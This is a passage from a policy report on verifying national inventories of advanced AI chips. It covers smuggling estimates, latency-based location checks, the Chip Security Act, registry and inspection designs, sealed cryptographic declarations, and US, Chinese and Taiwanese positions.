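An appendix to Baker's report lists the ways a state could acquire secret chips and matches each with methods mostly borrowed from nuclear inspection. Baker assumes a treaty that requires states to declare their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. He presents the system to show that reliable accounts are possible, and does not recommend that governments adopt it.

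A declared factory might report too little output, so Baker proposes installing instruments on its machines, monitoring its purchases of materials and watching its exits. The factory might also have undeclared machines, which inspectors would look for by comparing the building with its plans and searching for hidden rooms. To find undeclared factories, Baker would rely on satellites, equipment suppliers' sales records and inspections of suspicious sites.

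If chips did reach a secret data centre, investigators might still find them through satellite images, purchases of data-centre equipment and human sources. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against undeclared chips and three against tampering with declared ones. Baker tentatively considers the system highly reliable, partly because similar methods have worked well in nuclear arms control.

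Counting the layers can overstate the chance of detection, though, because a government that controls the factory, the customs service and the electricity company might defeat several layers with one decision. If five layers were independent and each had an even chance of detecting a violation, only about 3 percent of violations would escape them all. Baker's assessment also applies to "many" chips. The accompanying cost estimates assume that a serious violation requires 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, so the conclusion does not apply to a cluster of 100.

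### How small a cluster inspectors could find

An appendix to Scher and colleagues' draft covers small clusters. It rates the methods available at each cluster size and sets target dates, counted from the start of the agreement, for registering the clusters. The table gives the ratings for checking another state's declarations.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Target date | Satellite images | Inspections | Sales records and whistleblowers |
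|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No use | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No use | Somewhat useful | Very useful |

For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the target dates roughly match how long a cluster would need to complete a forbidden training run. A cluster of 1,000 H100s should be in the register two days before it could finish such a run. The largest clusters could exceed the limit within hours, so Scher and colleagues want governments to be watching them before the agreement begins. Most of the world's chips are in these large sites, so most of the computing power would be accounted for within the first few days.

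The draft's ratings are judgements, and the timetable depends on governments wanting to find the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could deliberately undermine its own search. Foreign inspectors might then have only partial sales records and any informants who come forward. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would still be at considerable risk of discovery, but one of 100 could probably stay hidden much longer.

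### Chips already diverted to China

Smuggling under existing export controls gives some idea of how many chips can escape a system based on documents. Scher and colleagues put the number of H100s smuggled into China at 100,000 to 1 million, but give no source for the range. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

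The two estimates are compatible, but both are extremely uncertain. A million H100s would be almost 7 percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents sold by early 2026, and 100,000 would be less than 1 percent. In the earlier example, the same tenfold difference meant a breakout could take either 12 days or almost four months, so an inspector who had to allow for either number could not estimate the time with much confidence.

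Criminal cases provide firmer evidence, though they cover only the operations investigators discovered. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A billion dollars would buy about 32,000 H100s at about $31,000 each. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Supermicro, the server maker. In another case, from November 2025, the alleged route ran through Thailand and Malaysia.

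*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* also cites Senator Mike Rounds's office as saying that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. Those transactions total at least $800 million, or about 26,000 H100s at the same price. This is far below the middle estimate of 140,000, so either most smuggling remains undiscovered, the known networks are much larger than the minimum, or the estimate is too high.

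An export declaration records what a company says about the buyer and destination of its chips. A false destination can look as plausible on paper as a true one, particularly if someone inside a trusted company is involved. To check the declaration, someone has to see the chips at their destination, or the chips have to provide evidence of where they are.

### Location verification

A chip can provide such evidence by signing a random message, as it would in an inspection, while a server at a known place times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Because the message has to travel both ways, each millisecond of delay allows for at most 150 km of distance:

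maximum distance = 150 km × delay in milliseconds

If a chip declared to be in Malaysia replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be no more than 1,500 km from that server. Mainland China is over 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not there. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

The method is less useful close to a border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within about one millisecond to rule out a location across the border. The chip seems farther away than it is because signals in optical cables travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply may also come from a nearby chip.

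For an inventory, this is a good way to check between inspections which country a declared chip is in. It is too imprecise to show which of two neighbouring buildings the chip is in, and it does not show who is using the chip. It also cannot detect an undeclared chip that never responds.

A declared chip may stop responding for innocent reasons, such as a hardware fault. Avellar notes that the method also works poorly before chips are installed, while they are in transit or storage. Avellar therefore suggests using delays as a first alarm, followed by a video or physical inspection when something looks wrong.

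#### Status in products

Avellar considers the method feasible within about a year, because newer chips already have the necessary security features. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from such delays. But optional software is of little use against an owner who won't install it. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling location tracking with important security updates, which would reach many ordinary users but not a government project willing to do without the updates. They also doubt that current chips' security could withstand a determined state.

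#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to protect advanced chips against diversion. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. According to ZDNet Korea, the department would also have a year to write rules for reporting unauthorised movements and changes of end user.

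The committee's version of the bill does not require every chip to respond to signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could choose from several mechanisms, including periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. ZDNet Korea adds that the department could accept existing security practices and waive some requirements if they threatened US competitiveness. The law could therefore result in anything from near-constant location checks to occasional audits.

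Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects to the word "periodic" because a site that knows when inspectors are coming can remove evidence first. The objection is sound. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason, and the sampling formula above assumes that nobody can prepare the stock for the inspection.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. This is one supporter's account, although it fits Avellar's assessment.

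In November 2026, senators were considering the bill and two others on chip security for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Rehman expected the defence bill's final text in December. Even if the chip security bill passes, it will cover chips sent abroad but not the large stock inside the United States.

### Looking for undeclared sites

#### Power use and satellite images

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 11 megawatts, based on the 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent calculated earlier. It would need substantial cooling equipment and probably its own electrical substation, both of which satellites can photograph. But satellite images cannot identify the chips or show what they are computing, so inspectors can use them only to choose which buildings to visit.

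Other industries use as much electricity as data centres, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre. They think large data centres are unlikely to be running on buried power lines already, because satellite images would probably have shown the construction.

Detailed electricity records would make the search easier, but a map of a country's power grid would also help an attacker. Harack and colleagues suggest that a secure computer under joint control could compare a state's declared grid with another state's estimates, without showing either side the other's data. They warn that the answers might still leak information. The inspecting state could design its questions to locate important parts of the grid, and the inspected state could learn how much foreign intelligence agencies already know.

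#### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a visit to a site where another party suspects a violation. Inspectors should be able to tell quickly whether a site houses a large data centre, because rows of server racks and cooling equipment are hard to mistake for anything else. Deciding which sites to inspect is more difficult.

Nuclear inspectors have depended heavily on intelligence agencies to find undeclared facilities. Baker examined the four states where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In the first three, the investigations began mainly or entirely because of intelligence tips. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War, so none of the four investigations began mainly through the agency's ordinary procedures. However, almost all of these examples come from states that had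 not accepted the stronger inspection rules of the Additional Protocol.

A chip agency would probably depend on tips at least as much as nuclear inspectors do, because it could not search for radioactive dust. As Harack and colleagues note, sharing evidence of a secret site can reveal how it was obtained, so a government may keep quiet about a violation. A government may also request an inspection mainly to get inside a sensitive building. The agency would need a rule for how much evidence justifies a visit, and a way to inspect the building without exposing unrelated secrets.

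#### Whistleblowers

People who build, repair or use a secret data centre may know about it long before an inspector does. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill would also protect employees from dismissal or harassment. It still needs House approval and the president's signature.

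Researchers disagree about how well whistleblowing would work against a state. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful even for clusters of sixteen chips. They argue that governments would adopt the treaty they propose only if many people were worried about AI, and that some of those people would report violations. Harack and colleagues are more sceptical, because a government can staff a secret project with loyal people and keep everyone else away from it.

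Both arguments are plausible, but they apply to different violators. A smuggling company needs drivers, accountants and customers, any of whom might want the reward. A military laboratory with 100 chips needs far fewer people and can punish them severely for talking. Rewards are therefore likely to expose more commercial smuggling than secret state projects.

### What stays invisible

Chips that left the factory before the accounts began are the largest gap. Investigators can use sales records to trace many of them to their first buyer, but some have since changed hands, and resellers may have closed or lost their files. If investigators accounted for 99 percent of a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 150,000 would exceed the 130,000 that allowed 90 days' warning in the breakout example.

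Governments could reduce the gap by giving owners incentives to declare their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips from their owners, including broken ones, or offering cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored buildings. This should work for a company that had forgotten about chips in a storeroom, but it would not persuade a government that had deliberately kept a reserve. Such a reserve would at least shrink as its chips wore out.

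An undeclared factory is a more lasting problem because it can keep adding to the hidden stock. Building one from scratch would be hard to hide because it would need specialised machines, very pure materials, a source of fast memory and experienced engineers. Scher and colleagues think the supply chain for leading chips would be hard to copy in secret, partly because only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has produced AI chips without those machines, and foreign sales records will be less useful for detecting a secret factory as China makes more of its own equipment.

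The secret factory would not have to be very large. If its processors were half as fast as an H100 and each wafer yielded 30 working ones, it would need about 8,700 wafers, or some 720 a month, to produce 130,000 H100-equivalents in a year. Large commercial factories process tens of thousands of wafers a month, so a small production line inside an existing plant could be harder to notice than a new building. Baker's searches for undeclared machines and checks on materials might find it, but only if inspectors could enter the plant, and a plant that officially made only phone chips might not be on their list.

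## Who would hold the accounts, and why states and companies might refuse

Someone has to receive the registers and notices, compare them and decide who else may read them. That could be a national agency, two rival governments exchanging data directly, an international agency or a non-profit registry.

| Keeper | Nearest existing model | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National agency | BIS | Can punish companies under domestic law | Gives rivals no assurance |
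| US-China exchange | New START | Needs only two signatures | Leaves out chips in other countries |
| International agency | IAEA | Can match exporters' reports with importers' | Takes years to set up |
| Non-profit registry | None on this scale | Can start without a treaty | Cannot force anyone to report |

BIS is the closest thing to a national keeper of the accounts today. Its November 2026 rule brings in monthly export reports and gives data centres a reason to keep better records. Katten advises operators to track how much computing each group of related customers uses across linked sites, and a government could later ask for those figures. But China has little reason to trust a total that only American officials have checked.

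In a direct exchange, each government would give the other its figures, but either could stop on its own, as Russia did when it suspended New START. The exchange would also leave out chips in Malaysia or the Gulf unless both governments agreed to report what their companies hold abroad.

### What earlier treaties chose

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties dated 1959 to 2015. They did this at a two-day research event in April 2026, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

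In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. An institution supplied the inspectors for 4.9 percent of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties and 47.4 percent in multilateral ones, which is consistent with counts of 3 out of 61 and 18 out of 38.

A neutral secretariat is useful partly because states don't have to arrange inspections pair by pair. Two states need only one arrangement, but twenty states that all inspect each other need 190. Governments also find a secretariat's conclusions harder to dismiss as political. Still, more than half of the multilateral mechanisms in the comparison had no institutional inspectors, and the comparison doesn't show whether mechanisms that had them caught more violations.

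Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new agency modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud use, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. In their data, institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other did.

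They also want some anomalies to trigger an inspection automatically, because states hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful protector. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. Chip accounts suit automatic triggers well, because software can open a case whenever the serial numbers reported by a sender and a receiver differ, without a government having to make an accusation.

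Staffing is a problem for the wider plan because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that only counted chips could largely avoid competing for these engineers, since technicians and auditors can check serial numbers.

### Access to chips as the reward

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would give countries a material reason to join. Members would refuse to sell the most advanced chips to countries that an international AI agency had not certified, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its members from exporting nuclear material to non-nuclear states without IAEA safeguards.

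He would build it in stages:

1. Each chip gets a unique identifier, and producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a registry.
2. A chain of custody shows who is responsible for each chip. If one disappears, its last recorded holder has to answer for it. Auditors make random visits to factories, suppliers and data centres.
3. Manufacturers add security features to chips, possibly including one that disables a chip unless it keeps receiving electronic approval.
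4. Members stop selling advanced chips to countries outside the system.

The threat works because chips become outdated quickly. If world capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, a country that can neither buy nor make chips keeps only 30 percent of its former share after one year and 9 percent after two.

Belfield thinks a minimal registry could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would cover much of the world's supply, but it would miss Huawei entirely, as well as Oracle's purchases from other suppliers. He also described smuggling as relatively small and Chinese self-sufficiency as years if not decades away. Later estimates that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 make his view of smuggling look optimistic, and Huawei's production makes the threat weaker against China than against almost anyone else.

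Belfield expects the agency to begin with US allies and without China. Such a group could support export controls, but it could give Washington and Beijing little information about each other's chip stocks. He also acknowledges that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent a system in which chip-making countries decide who deserves chips.

### A registry without a treaty

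A non-profit could start keeping the accounts before governments reach any agreement. One design is an "Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database", or OHGOOD. Manufacturers would register each new chip, and buyers would have to confirm every sale, since a seller could otherwise claim to have passed on chips it still had. Sales and rentals would reach the register within about a week. The register could drop chips sold to low-risk owners, but it would keep the retailer's order number in case a chip later turned up in a large cluster.

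OHGOOD would have no police powers, so the design uses a refundable deposit to encourage accurate registration. The manufacturer would pay perhaps 5 percent of each chip's price, and whoever owned the chip would get the money back over five years if the registration stayed accurate. At $1,550 for a $31,000 chip and 10 million chips a year, the registry would collect $15.5 billion annually, making it a large financial institution as well as a database.

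The deposit should encourage honest companies to keep their paperwork current. It would hardly deter smugglers, because the price of an H200 on China's unofficial market rose by about $75,000 in the year to October, nearly fifty times the deposit.

The register would be public by default. Journalists and researchers could then find errors that officials had missed, but many owners would refuse to join for that reason.

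### Why transparency can be dangerous

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two American political scientists, give a general reason for such refusals in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). States want an agreement only if they can detect cheating. To do that they need information about the other side's weapons, and the same information could help them win a war. If V is the least information that a verifier needs and S is the most that the inspected state can safely reveal, an agreement is possible only when:

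V ≤ S

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq's fear of inspectors had some basis. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

Whether chip accounts can meet the condition depends on what they reveal and to whom. The case against reporting has five main premises, some of which can be answered better than others.

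#### Accounts reveal military capacity

A national chip total shows how much computing a government could mobilise in a crisis. Disclosing it is a bigger concern for the weaker side, which may prefer to keep its rival uncertain. China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. Its officials have argued that transparency favours the stronger power, and they could make the same argument about chips.

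Governments could agree to exchange only aggregate figures on their chips, but those totals are themselves part of the secret, and nobody can check them without more detail. Under New START, by contrast, the United States published the totals for both sides and kept the details of individual bases confidential.

Military sites could also be exempt, as they are under the voluntary nuclear agreements of the United States and China. This would protect military secrets, but a state could then legally move 130,000 H100s, enough for the 90-day breakout described earlier, into an exempt building. No arrangement fully answers this objection, because a rival would most want to count the very chips that a government most wants to keep secret.

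#### They give addresses to an attacker

A register that listed chips by building, hall and rack would help anyone planning an air strike or sabotage. The added risk is modest for large sites, since satellites can already find a data centre that draws 110 megawatts. But the register would also show what is inside them, and would reveal smaller sites that no satellite could pick out.

India and Pakistan provide a good precedent for confidential exchange. Every January since 1992, including during several military crises, they have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations under an agreement not to attack the listed sites. A US-China exchange could include a similar promise not to attack declared sites. Both governments would then have a reason to declare their sites fully, because undeclared ones would have no protection. The promise would be much less reassuring if thieves could steal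 the lists from a poorly protected registry.

#### They expose customers and sales

If a cloud company reports every delivery, a reader can see how fast it is growing and which supplier it prefers. A chip designer's reports reveal its customers. Belfield notes that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. But the chemical industry helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and supported it. That treaty has a confidentiality annex and a commission for disputes about leaks, and chip companies could reasonably demand similar protections.

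INFCIRC/153 prohibits the IAEA from passing a state's commercial secrets to other states. The agency can publish summaries of nuclear material only if its board and the states concerned agree. A state can keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as inspectors can go there to read it again.

Even if an agency publishes only national totals, it can reveal what a company owns. If two companies own nearly all the chips in a country, each can subtract its own stock from the total and closely estimate the other's. Statistical offices often withhold such totals, and a chip agency would have to do the same.

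#### They cost money

The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards. A chip agency with twice that budget would add about 0.1 percent to the price of one year's chips, assuming ten million chips at $31,000 each, or $310 billion in total. Companies would also pay for staff, scanning and secure storage of retired processors, but large companies already track equipment this valuable for insurance, tax and maintenance.

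Small owners have a better case for objecting to the cost. If an annual audit costs $20,000, it adds almost 4 percent to the price of seventeen H100s. The agency could pay for these owners' audits and let them file a short report.

#### They give governments control over private computing

A government that knows where the chips are can tax them, seize them or cut off owners it dislikes. Companies have reason to worry about this, since Belfield's own stages run from a harmless-looking registry to chips that stop working without official approval. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would create some routes to authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course is riskier.

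A law can restrict the data to inventory checks and put the registry in a different agency from the one that issues licences, but a later law could undo both protections. In 1942 Congress lifted the confidentiality of US census records, and officials used census data in rounding up Japanese Americans. An international keeper would be harder for one government to control, but American companies might distrust an agency with Chinese officials on its board even more. Better accounting methods cannot remove this objection, because it is about future politics.

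### Sealed records

Cryptography can reduce the conflict between checking reports and keeping their contents secret. In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a way to do this for nuclear declarations.

The method uses hashes, which are short numbers that a computer calculates from files. Changing even one character of a file changes its hash. The state writes a register with one entry per chip, adds a long random number to each entry, and hashes each entry with its number. It then combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one number is left. Every quarter it sends that number to the other side and keeps the register at home.

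Suppose an inspector later challenges entry 41,233. The state reveals the entry, its random number and the intermediate hashes (17 for a register of 100,000 chips) that the inspector needs to recalculate the final number. If the result matches the final number the state sent earlier, the state cannot have changed the entry since then. Serial numbers are easy to guess, so without the random numbers the other side could hash every likely entry and look for matches.

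The seal prevents a state from rewriting its list after learning what inspectors have found. It does not show that the list was complete, although finding an unlisted chip would be strong evidence of a violation.

Each challenge also reveals a site's address. Inspectors need about 300 random checks to detect a shortfall of 1 percent, and that many checks would have a 95 percent chance of revealing any given site that holds 1 percent of the chips. The chance is only 3 percent for a site that holds 0.01 percent. Sealed records therefore protect small sites quite well. They do little to hide large ones, which may be acceptable because satellites can see those anyway.

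### Where governments stand

#### The United States

US officials collect chip records to enforce export controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, so the agency that receives the reports does not decide alone how to use them. Morrison Foerster says companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

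VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so he seems unlikely to accept an international agency. But on 20 November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing.

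He also said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Such a ban would undermine one of his government's few sources of chip records, the monthly reports on US-owned sites abroad.

#### China and the dialogue

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. It is about the technology's risks and benefits, according to Stan (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

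In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the agenda for the US-China AI dialogue. The two countries would share methods for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in control, and open a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes his speech, and Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives the same list. The list does not include inventories, ceilings or notices of chip transfers.

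The clearest result from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA reports that neither government put this in a written statement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

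The incident channel could still become useful for chip accounts. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to lower the danger of war by misunderstanding. The centers soon carried routine treaty notifications as well, and later those under New START. A US-China channel could first carry warnings that a large shipment had disappeared, and later routine shipping notices.

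China has two reasons to be wary. Accounts showing where American chips had gone would help Washington enforce controls that Beijing opposes. Belfield's reward has also lost much of its appeal, because Beijing is itself limiting imports of Nvidia chips and Trump says he wants to sell China only "older chips". An exchange of accounts would be more attractive to Beijing if it covered American inventories as thoroughly as Chinese ones.

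#### Taiwan

TSMC's factory records would be the best starting point for almost any global chip account, but Taiwan could not easily join an agency as a state if China were a member. The IAEA has worked around this problem since 1971, when it recognised Beijing as China's only representative but continued to inspect Taiwan's reactors under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

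Under a similar arrangement for chips, Taiwan's largest company, TSMC, would supply some of the most revealing data in the system, but Taiwan's government would have no vote on who could read it. The government could insist that only inspectors see factory data and that Beijing be told only whether production matched the declarations.

US rules already treat Taiwan as a close partner. According to Holland & Knight, chip designers based there can still qualify as "authorized" under the November rule, while those from Israel and most other places outside two listed groups of countries cannot. Authorized status makes it easier for factories to ship a designer's chips.

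### Nvidia and its trade association

On 30 November Nvidia made a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The software lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia made the change as Congress was questioning how its chips had reached China, although its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, had opposed compulsory tracking in March.

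Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about half a percent of the 20 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted in the summer. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers that fail to comply.

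Nvidia also supports legislation to give the remote-access rules a firmer legal basis, and says it is confident that Congress and the administration will set "appropriate limits" on which chips companies may export and how many. So it accepts, at least in public, that governments can limit quantities, but it has not offered to give an international body its sales records.

The announcement weakens the association's claim that tracking may be infeasible, but Nvidia would still keep the records. A company that earns its money from chip sales has a reason to overlook a good customer's missing chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act, as drafted, would accept company attestations. Regulators who chose that option would be relying on the industry's word.

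### After a false or late report

The IAEA usually starts by treating a late or inconsistent report as a mistake. It asks the state for clarification, which INFCIRC/153 obliges the state to provide, and may remeasure the material. If the agency still cannot rule out diversion, its Board of Governors can demand specific action and report the state to the UN Security Council. The board must first give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it.

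A reporting failure can take many years to reach the Security Council. In 1991 Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium, less than a fifth of one effective kilogram, and did not report it until 2003. By then the IAEA was also investigating much larger undeclared facilities. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006, fifteen years after the import.

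The board has also been lenient. South Korea revealed in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council. The quantities were small and South Korea cooperated, but a less friendly government might not have received the same treatment.

Chips from a large stolen shipment could be used to exceed the MIRI draft's training limit within days, so the first response has to be automatic, without waiting for a board to decide. An overdue receipt could suspend further shipments to that buyer, and a second could trigger a full count. Officials could then take more time to decide whether someone had lied.

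National law already provides heavy penalties for companies. Under US export law, wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $310 million for 5,000 H100s at $31,000 each. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system.

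Severe penalties can also discourage corrections. According to Katten, BIS encourages companies to disclose possible violations of an existing rule on data centres that mainly serve Chinese customers. But Morrison Foerster says some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier projects are contestable. A company that corrects its records may therefore be admitting a violation it doesn't believe it committed. A new register should start with an amnesty for chips that owners declare by the first deadline, and reserve the harshest penalties for undeclared chips discovered later.

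Punishing the two largest AI powers would be much harder. The United States and China can both veto Security Council action, and the MIRI draft would also give each a veto. Most countries would suffer badly if they lost access to new chips, but China makes some of its own, and the United States is home to most of the companies that would have to enforce the ban. If either country filed a false report, the other's main remedy would be to stop complying.
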